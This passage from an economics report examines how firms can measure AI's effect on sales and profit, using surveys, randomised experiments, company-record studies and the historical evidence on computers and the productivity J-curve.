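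The surveys' sponsors also have an interest in the answer. Version 1 is a consultancy, and a low figure suggests that its potential clients need help. The American survey comes from the Wharton School and GBK Collective, a marketing consultancy where Korst is a partner. A high figure supports their description of AI as a maturing investment from which companies now demand results. Each sponsor chose a question likely to produce the kind of number it published, though that doesn't make either number false.

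Many respondents seem to have reported returns that their companies had not measured. In the American survey, 74% said the return on generative AI had been positive so far, but only about 43% of companies tracked profit or loss specific to AI, so at least 31% reported a positive return without tracking it. The question also asked them to answer "based on internal conversations with colleagues and senior leadership", which is a reasonable way to learn what a company believes about its returns but not a way to establish what it has found.

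Answers varied with rank. Among vice-presidents and more senior executives, 45% called the return on AI significantly positive, compared with 27% of managers and directors. Managers and directors were twice as likely to say it was too early to tell. If companies had a well-established figure for the return, people at different levels would be more likely to agree on it. Senior executives may be more positive because they see gains across the whole company that managers can't, or because they hear mostly good news from people who want their budgets renewed.

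Only 59% of companies with revenue of at least $2 billion reported formal measurement, compared with 74% of smaller ones, even though very large companies should find small effects easiest to measure. The large companies were also less likely to report a positive return (57%, against 76–80% of smaller ones), and a quarter said it was too early to tell. Their projects may be slower and more complicated, and they may also set a higher standard of evidence.

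Putting the surveys together shows how strongly the share of firms that see a gain depends on the question.

| What respondents said about AI | Share |
|---|---|
| The return on investment has been positive (Korst and Puntoni, 2025) | 74% |
| It has had some positive effect on earnings (McKinsey survey cited by Benaich, 2026) | 37% |
| It has had any effect, up or down, on sales per employee over three years (Yotzov and colleagues, 2026) | 11% |

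The same executive could truthfully give all three answers. A company with revenue of $2 billion might spend $5 million on AI and save $6 million on outside contracts. It would earn a 20% return and increase its earnings by $1 million, but its sales per employee wouldn't change. Quoting only the 74% or only the 11% can make AI look like a success or a failure, but neither number measures how much profit AI caused.

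The Wharton researchers' 2026 survey found that strong returns on AI were nearly three times more common when companies measured growth (Business Wire, *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth*, 2026). This relates the choice of measure to the return, but doesn't show whether companies can tell what AI caused.

### Knowing the bill and knowing the benefit

Firms are getting better at tracking what AI costs them. Tinkoff and colleagues describe organisations as learning to deal with these costs while still trying to capture more of the benefits that workers get from using AI individually. Costs are easier to track because the supplier records how many tokens each request used and which account paid, but no supplier measures the benefit.

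Suppose the accounting firm becomes a heavy user and spends $960,000 a year on AI, and its staff use it to prepare 20,000 tax returns. With good metering, the firm knows that AI costs $48 per return. Whether that is a good price depends on how long each return would have taken without it:

net gain per return = (hours saved × cost of an hour) − cost of AI

At $50 an hour, the firm gains $2 per return if AI saves an hour and loses $23 if it saves half an hour. Over 20,000 returns, that is a gain of $40,000 or a loss of $460,000. More precise metering of the AI's cost would not resolve the uncertainty about time saved, which matters more to the total. Metering might show that the AI costs $46 or $50 per return, which would change the total by $40,000, while an error of half an hour in the time saved changes it by $500,000.

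A ratio that combines cost with output, such as Elisity's revenue per "bionic head", doesn't solve this, because it can rise for reasons other than AI. Tools that link each AI session to a finished piece of work can show that a feature cost $300 in tokens and that customers used it, but not whether programmers would have built the same feature without AI a week later.

With better cost data, a firm can find waste and work out how much benefit it needs from AI to break even. If AI costs $48 per tax return, the accountants only need to know whether it saves more or less than about 58 minutes on each one, which is easier than measuring the exact saving.

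A market price can sometimes stand in for the missing estimate. In McKinsey's August survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it in-house with AI coding tools. These firms know fairly well what they would have done without AI, since they had a product in mind and could get a price for it.

If the accounting firm turns down a product that costs $60,000 a year and builds a replacement with $10,000 of tokens and 200 hours of staff time at $50 an hour, it saves about $40,000 in the first year. This estimate is one of the more reliable a firm can get without an experiment, but it holds only if the firm would otherwise have bought the product and the replacement does the same job. Someone also has to maintain the new software, and if that takes more than 1,200 hours a year, buying the product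 would have been cheaper.

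## Can experiments and company records trace AI to sales and profit?

Most uses of AI don't replace anything with a market price, so a firm has to create its own comparison. The most reliable way is a randomised experiment, in which a lottery decides which customers, workers or branches get the AI. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody recorded, such as ambition or loyalty. A rise in fees or the closure of a rival affects both groups. The results of the group without AI therefore show roughly how the other group would have done without it, which the accounting firm had no figure for.

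### What the firm randomises

An experiment can randomly assign AI to customers, tasks, workers, teams, branches or whole firms, and that choice determines which effects it can detect. Suppose the accounting firm gives AI to 50 of its 100 staff. It will learn whether AI helps them draft tax returns faster, but not whether the firm completes more returns, because every draft goes to the same few reviewers. If the staff with AI send the reviewers more drafts than they can handle, the other 50 will wait longer for their reviews, and that delay will show up as a benefit of AI when the firm compares the two groups.

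Experiments on customers can go wrong in the same way. Imagine a shop with 100 sofas in stock, all of which would sell anyway. If a chatbot helps half the shoppers decide sooner, they might buy 55 sofas and leave 45 for the other half. In the experiment, the chatbot would appear to have raised sales by 22%, although the shop would sell 100 sofas either way.

Experiments on larger units avoid this error because each unit has its own reviewers and stock. If a branch has its own reviewers, for example, an experiment can measure whether the whole branch completes more returns. But there are fewer large units to study, and an experiment on whole firms needs an outside organiser.

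### Seven experiments at one retailer

The online retailer with the shopping chatbot best shows what an experiment on customers can do. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), another version of the paper discussed earlier, describes all seven of the retailer's tests, which ran between September 2023 and June 2024.

| Use of AI | Size and length of test | What the comparison group got | Result |
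|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | 44,614 shoppers, two months | A message that no service was available | Sales up 16.3% |
| Better translation of searches | 1.8 million shoppers, nine days per language | Basic translation | Sales up 2.9% |
| Product descriptions | 4.8 million shoppers, one week per language | Existing human-written text, if any | Sales up 2.1% |
| Marketing messages to phones | 13.7 million shoppers, one day | Human-written messages | No detectable effect on sales (+1.6%) |
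| Titles for Google adverts | 1.2 million products, 12 days | Sellers' own titles | No detectable effect on sales (−4.5%) |
| Contesting customers' payment disputes | About 30,000 shoppers, two months | Human agents | Success rate up 15% |
| Translation of live support chats | About 200,000 shoppers, one month | Agents writing in English | Satisfaction up 5.2% |

The last two results come from the retailer's own analysts, who did not report whether they were statistically significant.

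A retail platform suits such tests unusually well. Its software can randomly assign each of millions of shoppers to one version and show them that version every time. Shoppers usually buy within days of seeing the AI's work, and the platform records all of a shopper's purchases under the same customer number. It can also hold prices constant. The accounting firm has none of these advantages. Its clients buy once a year, talk to one another and expect the same service.

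The retailer's test of marketing messages found no detectable effect on sales, but it was too imprecise to show whether there was one. Although it was the largest of the seven tests, only about 0.16% of the shoppers bought anything that day. Only about 40% of the AI group received an AI-written message, which made any effect harder to detect. Judging by the test's standard error, the true effect on sales could plausibly have been anywhere from −5% to +8%.

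An experiment also measures AI only against what the comparison group received. The chatbot's 16.3% gain in sales is relative to no service at all. When the retailer compared the chatbot with human agents, Fang and colleagues found no significant difference in sales. If the retailer would otherwise have hired agents, the chatbot's contribution was mainly the wages it saved. If it would have left the questions unanswered, as it did at the time, the contribution was the extra sales. Both comparisons are valid, but the firm has to know which alternative it would have chosen. A combination of chatbot and human agents sold 11.5% more than human agents alone, though the evidence was weaker.

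The result of the search test also depends on what the AI replaced. The retailer tested AI search in Arabic, Japanese and Polish, which its old translation system had handled badly. AI-written product descriptions raised sales by 6.5% for products with fewer than 50 words of existing text, but had no significant effect for products with more. A firm whose search and product descriptions are already good should expect smaller gains.

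This weakens the paper's most quotable figure, an estimate that four of the tools together add $4.63 to $5.18 in sales per consumer per year. More than half of that comes from search, and the calculation assumes that a shopper repeats the nine-day gain about 40 times a year. It also adds the four gains as if they never overlapped. To measure the effect of all its AI at once, the retailer would have to keep a random group of customers away from every AI tool for months, and by 2025 it had more than 60 of them.

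### From the retailer's sales to its profit

Fang and colleagues treat the higher sales as a gain in total factor productivity, because the retailer used no more labour or capital in the workflows. But the AI is itself an input, and they did not observe what the retailer paid to build and run it. They say plainly that they can't estimate the return on investment. A firm that knows its costs could take the next step:

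change in profit per shopper = profit margin × extra sales per shopper − cost of AI per shopper

The chatbot added 27 cents of sales per shopper over two months. If the retailer keeps 20% of each extra dollar after paying for the goods and delivery, the chatbot pays for itself only if it costs less than about 5.5 cents per shopper. The plausible range for extra sales runs from about 8 to 46 cents, which is 1.7 to 9.3 cents of profit before the cost of the AI. If the chatbot cost 3 cents per shopper, the retailer could be doing anything from losing 1.3 cents to gaining 6.3 cents on each one, so even the experiment that proved most clearly that AI raised sales might not show that it raised profit.

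Some of the extra sales might also be purchases that shoppers would have made a month later, and the experiments were too short to rule this out. But customers didn't return more products or leave worse ratings, and in tests of two of the tools they didn't buy less elsewhere on the platform.

Fang and colleagues infer from the retailer's rapid expansion of AI that it was probably earning more from AI than it spent on it. Requests to its AI tools rose from about 50 million a day in mid-2024 to more than a billion a day a year later. A retailer that runs experiments this good probably had reasons for expanding, but usage is only a proxy for profit, as Uber's experience shows.

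Smaller merchants could pool their customers in a shared experiment. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of a sales agent called Javo on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors. The company that makes Javo ran the trial. Each visitor was randomly shown Javo, no agent, an agent built on a general-purpose AI model or, on 20 of the sites, a human chat service. On the 85 sites that took payments, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent (confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). This estimate includes visitors who never opened the chat and subtracts refunds and cancellations.

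The comparison with human sales staff is weaker because it counts only visitors who started a conversation. About 11.3% of those who chatted with Javo bought something or became a promising sales lead, compared with 11.2% of those who chatted with a person. But the two chat windows differed and may have attracted different kinds of visitor, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups were alike. If the groups were alike, most of Javo's value at those sites would come from lower costs, since Tannenbaum puts its cost per conversation at 1.8% of a human's. The seller of a product has an interest in such results, so a merchant with enough traffic should repeat the test on its own site.

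### Experiments that stop at the task

Most studies inside firms measure work instead of money. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed customer-support agents as their company gave them an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and novices 34% more, according to AI Native Landscape's *Generative AI at Work*. Most agents got the assistant in a staged rollout, not by lottery, although that article calls the study a randomised trial. The data end in 2022, so the figures describe much weaker AI than firms use now.

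A later experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba did use a lottery and measured more than speed. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that support agents with an AI assistant served customers faster and received higher ratings, while customers had to try again about as often. However, when the best agents used the assistant, they responded more slowly at some stages of the conversation and more of their customers came back right away. A firm that measured only average speed would have missed this. Knowing it might be worth more than knowing the average, because the firm could then give the assistant to the agents it helps.

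*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in teams, with or without AI. People working alone with AI produced ideas that were about as good as those of teams without it. The experiment measured the quality of proposals, so it doesn't show whether AI increased sales.

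The design varies two things at once, so its four groups let a firm compare what AI adds to people working alone with what it adds to teams. This shows whether AI and teamwork are complements. The bank with 500 branches could test its AI tools and new loan workflow in the same way. But with 125 branches in each group, it could reliably detect only a gain of about 3.6% of profit or more, and the combination actually earns half that.

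METR's experiments with programmers are the best evidence that people misjudge AI's effect on their own work. The 16 participants in early 2025 thought AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies, but programmers may still misjudge AI's effect because they can't see how long a task would have taken without it. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey recalled that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, while the first experiment was under way. METR surveyed different people and asked about value, not speed, so both results could be right. Still, finance chiefs have reason to be wary of any estimate based on how productive staff feel.

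The follow-up experiment covered more than 800 tasks but gave no reliable figure, mainly because some programmers would not work without AI. METR believes programmers were faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much faster.

The experiment had other problems besides refusals. One programmer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others started an AI agent on one task and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long the first task had taken. Some also took on different kinds of work because they had AI, and comparing times on the same task can't measure the value of that change.

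METR is considering several remedies, each with a drawback. It could randomise people instead of tasks, so that each programmer uses AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody could hold back particular tasks, but more people would refuse to join, and the experiment would need more participants to be equally precise. METR could also set the tasks itself, which would remove the programmers' choice of tasks but make the work less like their real jobs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI.

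### Experiments on whole firms

An experiment that randomises whole businesses can measure AI's effect on revenue and profit directly, including the effects of every bottleneck and reorganisation. In one experiment, researchers gave a random group of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to a business assistant built on GPT-4, an AI model from 2023. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* reports that the average effect on sales and profit was close to zero. Revenue and profit rose by 15% for owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median, and fell by nearly 10% for the rest.

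If the researchers split the businesses evenly between treatment and control groups, they could reliably detect only an average effect of at least about 0.22 standard deviations. Small firms' profits vary so much that this could easily be a fifth of profit, so the study could have missed a sizeable average effect. The difference between strong and weak businesses is more informative, because it suggests that the same tool can help or harm depending on who decides what to do with its advice.

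*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. All of them received AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. The treated group also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice. The treated startups found 44% more uses for AI, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others, the largest financial effect in any of these experiments. Because every startup received AI, the experiment measures the value of knowing where to use it.

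Revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of startups, so the average depends on a few successes. Suppose each group has 250 startups, of which 25 earn $10,000 and the others nothing. If one startup in the treated group earns $235,000 instead of $10,000, that group's average revenue becomes 1.9 times the other group's, although its other 249 startups do no better. The researchers planned to limit the influence of extreme figures, so a single startup probably doesn't explain their result. But a typical startup should not expect to double its revenue by attending such workshops.

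The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The plan, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), lists revenue as a secondary outcome. The primary outcomes were the number of uses for AI, an index of progress and whether the startup survived for six months after the programme. Treated startups' demand for outside capital was also 39.5% lower. According to the plan, the researchers measured this demand by asking founders how much investment they expected to need. The Institute's article says the result proves that AI lets firms grow without a proportional increase in inputs, but founders' expectations can't prove that. Finding the effect on profit would require the startups' actual costs, which the plan lists as another secondary outcome.

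### What company records can add

A firm that can't or won't hold a lottery may still have records it can use for difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed rather than their levels. If average profit rose from $1.10 million to $1.15 million at the bank branches that got AI, and from $1.00 million to $1.03 million at the branches still waiting, the estimated effect of AI is $20,000 per branch. This is correct only if average profit in both groups would have risen by the same amount without AI.

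That depends mostly on how the bank chose the first branches. If managers sent AI to the branches they expected to grow fastest, the $20,000 includes that growth. The bank can check for this by comparing the two groups' growth rates in earlier years. Better still, it can choose the rollout order at random. Every branch still gets the AI, the delay costs little if the rollout was going to take months anyway, and the bank's records become data from an experiment.

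Comparing firms is harder, because firms choose whether to adopt AI and researchers often can't tell which ones have. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no significant association between adoption and revenue per employee at large US companies from 2016 to 2025, and it makes no causal claim. Deep adoption had reached only 5.7% by 2025, so there was little for such a comparison to detect.

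Babina (2026) warns in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that the choice of data can change the conclusion, because some datasets record which firms invent AI, some record which firms use it, and some record what investors believe. Rice and Guerrini (2026) identify adopters in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* from what companies tell investors on earnings calls. JPMorganChase identifies small businesses as adopters when they pay for AI services from their bank accounts. Payments are better evidence of use than statements on earnings calls, but they don't capture the use of free tools.

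### A study of US banks

*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) makes the boldest claim from such records, that adopting generative AI cut US banks' return on equity by 4.28 percentage points. The average return was 10.8%, so a typical bank would have lost about two-fifths of its profit. The paper refines difference-in-differences by comparing adopters with a mix of other banks, weighted so that the mix's past profits resemble those of the adopters.

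The evidence for this claim is weak. The dataset covers 809 banks, but the estimate compares only ten adopters with 36 others. A bank counts as an adopter if its regulatory filings mention any term on a list that includes "digital transformation" as well as "ChatGPT". Kikuchi reports similar results after excluding routine risk warnings, but a mention still doesn't show that a bank used AI in any important way. The data also leave out what the banks spent on AI, so they can't show that AI costs caused the fall. The treatment period begins in early 2023, when several US regional banks failed. If the ten adopters were more exposed to that crisis than the comparison banks, the estimated effect of AI would include damage from the crisis.

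The study's quarter-by-quarter results also contradict its headline finding. Before the adopters first mentioned AI, their profitability was already falling relative to the comparison banks. In the quarter when they mentioned it, their return on assets went from 0.10 percentage points below the comparison to 0.30 points above. Kikuchi interprets this as a J-curve, with the costs of preparation coming first. But the method assumes the two groups followed the same trend until adoption, and these results show they didn't. The study therefore doesn't separate the effect of AI from other differences between banks that write about it and banks that don't.

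A study of US manufacturers that drew on surveys run with the Census Bureau provides better evidence for an early loss. MIT Sloan reports that the short-term losses after adopting AI were greatest at older firms, which struggled to keep up practices such as monitoring production targets. If adopting AI disrupts a firm's ordinary measurements, the firm may be least able to track AI's effects during this early period, when it most needs to.

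### A method still waiting for real firms

Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, proposes a way around the problem that firms choose whether to adopt. Instead of comparing adopters with non-adopters, it compares firms by how much of their work AI could do, judging by the staff they employed in 2019–2021, before ChatGPT existed:

exposure = sum over occupations of (share of payroll × share of tasks that AI can do)

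If accountants are 70% of the accounting firm's payroll, and AI can do 60% of their tasks and 20% of everyone else's, the firm's exposure is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.48. The firm hired those accountants without foreseeing ChatGPT, so if productivity rose faster after 2022 at more exposed firms than at less exposed firms in the same industry, AI is a plausible cause.

The method can also estimate whether later adopters gain less than early ones. Suppose AI adoption is 10 percentage points higher among firms with medium exposure than among firms with low exposure, and their productivity has grown by 0.5 points more. The additional adopters must have gained about 5% each. If adoption is another 20 points higher among highly exposed firms, but their productivity has grown by only 0.6 points more than that of medium-exposure firms, the next group of adopters gained about 3% each. Forecasts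 that apply the early adopters' 5% gain to the whole economy would then be too high.

Agyekum has not yet applied the method to real firms. The published results come from 20,000 simulated firms, built to resemble Statistics Canada's business records. Agyekum built diminishing returns into the data and the method recovered them, which shows that the calculations work but not how AI affects actual companies. The simulation also showed that, with only about 40 industries, a common check for whether groups were on the same path before adoption raises false alarms far too often.

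With real data, the method would separate the effect of AI from the effect of firms' choices better than the bank study does, though not completely. Firms with many accountants and programmers differ from others in their industry in ways besides their exposure to AI. For example, they may have gained more from remote work or from the demand for digital services after the pandemic. Even a perfect result would describe only the average effect across many firms. A finance chief could use it as a benchmark, but not to determine how AI had affected one company's profit.

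### Which design suits which firm

| Design | What it can trace to AI | How far towards profit | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise customers | Purchases, refunds and repeat business | To sales, and to profit if the firm adds its margins and AI costs | Online firms with tens of thousands of customers or more |
| Randomise tasks | Time and quality on each task | Stops at the task | Firms whose staff will do some work without AI |
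| Randomise workers or teams | Output, quality and the effect of combining AI with other changes | Usually stops at output, and can miss bottlenecks elsewhere | Firms with hundreds of people in similar jobs |
| Randomise branches, or the order of a rollout | Local sales, costs and profit | To branch profit, but only for large effects | Chains with hundreds of similar sites |
| Randomise whole firms | Revenue, costs and profit after reorganisation | To profit, as an average over many firms | Researchers, investors and business programmes |
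| Difference-in-differences on a rollout without a lottery | Anything the firm recorded before and after | To branch profit, if the groups were on the same path | Firms that kept a baseline and didn't pick the best branches first |
| Compare firms by earlier exposure to AI | Productivity across groups of firms | Stops at productivity | Statistical agencies and researchers with access to their data |
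| Compare firms that mention AI with firms that don't | An association, not an effect | Reaches reported profit without showing what caused it | Anyone with public filings |

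## Did firms learn to measure the returns to computers?

Firms faced much the same problem with computers. US companies bought them in large numbers during the 1970s and 1980s, and for years hardly anyone could show that the computers were profitable. If firms eventually learned to measure the return and did better as a result, the forecast about AI has a precedent. Economists learned to detect the average return on computers across hundreds of firms, but there is much less evidence that individual firms learned to measure their own.

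### The productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Brynjolfsson and Hitt, *Beyond Computation*, 2000). In the US, computing capacity had grown enormously, but labour productivity growth had slowed from more than 3% a year in the 1960s to about 1% in the 1980s.

Early studies of information technology (IT) mostly supported Solow's view. *The Three Faces of IT Value* (Hitt and Brynjolfsson, 1994) describes several of them. Gary Loveman examined data from 1978 to 1984 on 60 manufacturing divisions and found no detectable gain in output from extra IT spending. Catherine Morrison and Ernst Berndt studied 20 manufacturing industries and estimated that an extra dollar spent on IT returned about 80 cents. Paul Strassmann found no relationship between computer spending and business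 performance.

In 1993 Erik Brynjolfsson sorted the possible explanations into four:

- Mismeasurement: computers improved the quality and variety of products, and official statistics missed much of the improvement.
- Lags: the gains were real but took years to arrive. Surveys of executives suggested two to five years.
- Redistribution: computers mainly helped firms steal business from one another, for example through better marketing.
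- Mismanagement: computers were not worth their cost, and managers bought them anyway because they couldn't tell.

Economists could test some of these explanations once they had data on individual companies.

### What company data revealed

In the early 1990s the International Data Group, a publisher and research company, surveyed large US companies every year about the computers they owned. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1996), in *Paradox Lost?*, used figures for more than 300 of these firms from 1988 to 1992 and found that computers raised output. According to their later review, most studies of this kind found that each dollar's worth of computers added more than 60 cents of output a year. Owning a dollar's worth of computers cost about 42 cents a year, largely because they lost value quickly.

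Hitt and Brynjolfsson's 1994 paper shows how the calculation works. It covers 367 firms and 1,248 yearly observations, and it estimates a production function, a formula that relates a firm's output to its inputs:

value added = constant × computers^0.031 × other capital^0.228 × labour^0.686

Value added is sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services, and the constant differs by year and sector. Each exponent is the percentage by which value added rises when that input rises by 1%. The average firm had $110 million of computers and $3.1 billion of value added. For that firm, an extra 1% of computers cost $1.1 million and was associated with about 0.031% more value added, or $950,000 a year. That is about 87 cents of value added a year for each extra dollar of computers. Subtracting 42 cents for the cost of owning the computers leaves a net gain of about 45 cents, though the true figure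 could plausibly have been from 5 to 85 cents.

An effect this small would have been very hard to detect in national statistics. Computers made up only 1.3% of the average firm's capital, so doubling them would have raised value added by about 2%. National statistics provide only one figure for each year, and a recession or a change in the oil price could hide a 2% effect. With data on hundreds of firms, economists could compare companies in the same year and sector, which had mostly faced the same economic conditions. Company data also capture some quality improvements that national statistics miss. If a firm uses computers to deliver faster, its sales may rise even if no official price index records the better service.

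But company data can't rule out that firms gained at their rivals' expense, because sales taken from a rival also count as higher output. The results suggest that computers weren't generally a waste of money for the firms that bought them, but they don't show how much the whole economy gained.

These results also don't prove that computers caused the higher output, because well-run firms may have bought more computers. Brynjolfsson and Hitt cite a 1997 study by Mark Doms, Timothy Dunne and Kenneth Troske, who found that factories using advanced technology had often been more productive before they installed it. Brynjolfsson and Hitt tried to correct for this with statistical methods that use earlier spending to predict later spending, and their estimates rose. This correction helps if a firm buys computers because it has had an unexpectedly good year, but it helps less if some firms are better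 managed year after year, since those firms would have bought more computers in the earlier years too.

When Brynjolfsson and Hitt compared each firm only with itself over time, the estimated effect of computers fell by about half. They attribute the other half to slow-changing features of the organisation, such as who makes decisions, that make computers more useful. That half could also include the effect of good management that would have raised output without computers. Either way, a badly organised firm could not expect to earn the full 87 cents by buying more machines.

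No firm in the sample could have produced this estimate from its own five years of figures. The estimate is also an average across 367 companies, so a firm could not have used it to judge whether its new ordering system was worth keeping.

### Productivity, profit and consumers

Hitt and Brynjolfsson argued that researchers had confused three questions about computers: whether they raised productivity, whether they raised profit, and whether they benefited consumers. They studied all three in the same firms.

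| What computers might improve | How Hitt and Brynjolfsson tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Compared value added at firms with more and fewer computers | About 87 cents of value added a year per dollar of computers, before the cost of owning them |
| Profit | Compared returns on assets, returns on equity and returns to shareholders | No detectable effect on either profit measure, and a small negative link with shareholder returns that was significant in only one of the five years |
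| Benefit to consumers | Calculated what falling computer prices were worth to buyers | $4.1 billion in 1990 |

The three results are compatible because, when every firm in an industry can buy the same computers, competition tends to pass the savings on to customers through lower prices. Hitt and Brynjolfsson point to banking, where Thomas Steiner and Diogo Teixeira had found in 1991 that IT created enormous value but also made it easier for new competitors to enter and undercut existing banks. Cash machines could have been well worth buying even if a bank's profit didn't rise, because customers might have left a bank without them. A bank that judged the machines by whether its profit rose could therefore have wrongly concluded that they had failed.

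The test was too weak to show that computers did not raise profit. Hitt and Brynjolfsson calculated that if their productivity estimate was right, computers should have added about 0.7 percentage points a year to the return on assets, or about a tenth of the 7.2% average. But even with 1,300 observations, the standard error of their estimate of this effect was 0.95 points. By the usual standard of 80% power, they could reliably detect only an effect of at least about 2.7 points, more than a third of the average firm's profit. They would have needed about 14 times as much data to reliably detect an effect of 0.7 points.

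The consumer benefit is also less directly measured than it sounds. Hitt and Brynjolfsson did not observe customers paying less. They worked out how much more computers were worth to the firms that bought them than the firms had paid, using this formula:

gain from a year's price fall = average ratio of computers to value added × logarithm of (old price ÷ new price) × value added

For 1990, this is 2.69% × 0.18 × $849 billion, or about $4.1 billion. They then assumed that competition passed the whole gain on to consumers.

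The formula infers the value of computers from how many computers firms bought at each price. *The Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare* (1996) applies similar methods to the whole US economy and estimates a net gain of $50 billion to $70 billion in 1987. It explicitly assumes that what buyers are willing to pay for IT accurately reflects what it is worth to them. If managers were buying computers blindly, as the mismanagement explanation holds, the calculation would count their mistakes as consumer benefits. The estimate therefore isn't evidence that firms knew what they were getting.

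### Gains that took years to appear

The measured return also depended on the length of time over which economists measured it. In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) followed 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994. When they related one-year changes in computers to one-year changes in output, computers earned about the same return as other investments. When they used changes over five to seven years, the contribution of computers was up to five times as large.

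Suppose a firm owned an extra $1 million of computers, which cost it $420,000 a year. After a year, it might have seen about $420,000 of extra output and decided that the computers had barely broken even. Several years later, the extra output could have been as much as $2.1 million a year. A firm that cancelled every project that had only broken even after 12 months would have cancelled many of its best ones.

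However, computers alone didn't earn the $2.1 million. Brynjolfsson and Hitt think the larger long-run effect came from combining computers with retrained staff and reorganised work, which also cost money. Stock prices give a rough idea of how much. Brynjolfsson and Shinkyu Yang found that investors valued large companies at $5 to $20 more for each dollar of computers the companies owned, but about $1 more for each dollar of ordinary capital. If investors were right, each dollar of computers came with $4 to $19 of other assets that didn't appear on the balance sheet. Dividing the whole gain by the cost of the computers alone would greatly exaggerate the return.

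A survey of about 400 large firms supports the idea that computers and organisation were complements. Firms that were above average both in IT and in how much they let individuals and teams make decisions were about 5% more productive than firms above average in only one.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how unrecorded investment can make a useful technology look like a failure at first. Suppose the accounting firm with 100 staff and $20 million in revenue takes ten people off client work for a year, and five for a second year, to redesign how it prepares tax returns. Each person would otherwise have brought in $200,000 a year. Each year's work on the redesign is worth the revenue given up to do it, and adds 25% of that amount to annual revenue from the following year on.

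| Year | Revenue | Value of redesign built that year | Revenue plus redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the redesign | $20.00m | $0 | $20.00m |
| 1 | $18.00m | $2.00m | $20.00m |
| 2 | $19.50m | $1.00m | $20.50m |
| 3 | $20.75m | $0 | $20.75m |

Revenue per worker falls by 10% in the first year, then rises by 8% and 6%. The staff produced as much as ever in the first year, but part of their output was a new way of working that no accountant recorded as an asset, so the firm appeared less productive. The books also exaggerate the later growth, because they leave out the $3 million asset that helped the same staff earn more revenue.

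The lost revenue adds up to $2.5 million, so the firm doesn't recover it until the sixth year, even if the redesign never needs updating. Before then, anyone who judged the project by its effect on revenue would have seen a net loss.

For the whole economy, the 2018 working paper by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) gives the error in measured productivity growth as:

true growth − measured growth = unrecorded investment per recorded dollar × recorded investment as a share of output × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

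Suppose every dollar of software investment comes with $2 of unrecorded training and reorganisation, and software investment is 2% of output. If that investment grows by 20% a year while the stock of software grows by 10%, official statistics understate productivity growth by 2 × 2% × (20% − 10%), or 0.4 percentage points. If investment growth later slows to 5% while the stock is still growing by 10%, the statistics overstate productivity growth by 0.2 points. The error disappears once both grow at the same rate.

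The 2021 paper estimates that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level, after adjusting for the unrecorded investment that went with computer hardware and software. In a revised abstract of the working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004. If the gap was still widening 30 years after Solow's remark, official figures were still understating growth, by about 0.3 percentage points a year. In their model, measured growth eventually overtakes true growth and the gap narrows, but for computers as a whole it had not begun to narrow by 2017.

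Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer the unrecorded assets from the stock market value of companies that own a lot of software and hardware. But investors also pay more for a company that can raise its prices because it has few competitors, and that pricing power isn't a productive asset. If software-heavy companies tend to have it, the method will count some of its value as hidden investment.

Electricity followed a similar course. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) draws on the economic historian Paul David's 1990 account. Factories had used belts to carry power from a steam engine to each machine. Replacing the belts with electric wiring and motors saved energy immediately. It also meant owners no longer had to arrange their machines around a central power source, but redesigning factory layouts took about a generation.

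### Early losses from AI in American factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the J-curve applies to AI. This is the study mentioned earlier, in which older firms suffered the largest losses after adopting AI. It combines two Census Bureau surveys, covering 2017 and 2021, with official records on tens of thousands of US manufacturing businesses. The results describe the AI of that period, such as systems that inspect products or predict demand, not chatbots or agents. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used any AI in 2021.

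Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. To better isolate the effect of AI, the researchers also compared plants according to whether a lack of AI skills had held them back, and estimated a productivity loss of about 44%. They stress that this figure applies only to businesses whose decision to adopt AI depended on such skills, not to digitally advanced firms that would have adopted it anyway. A loss that large might also mean that plants short of AI skills differed from the others in ways the data don't capture, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

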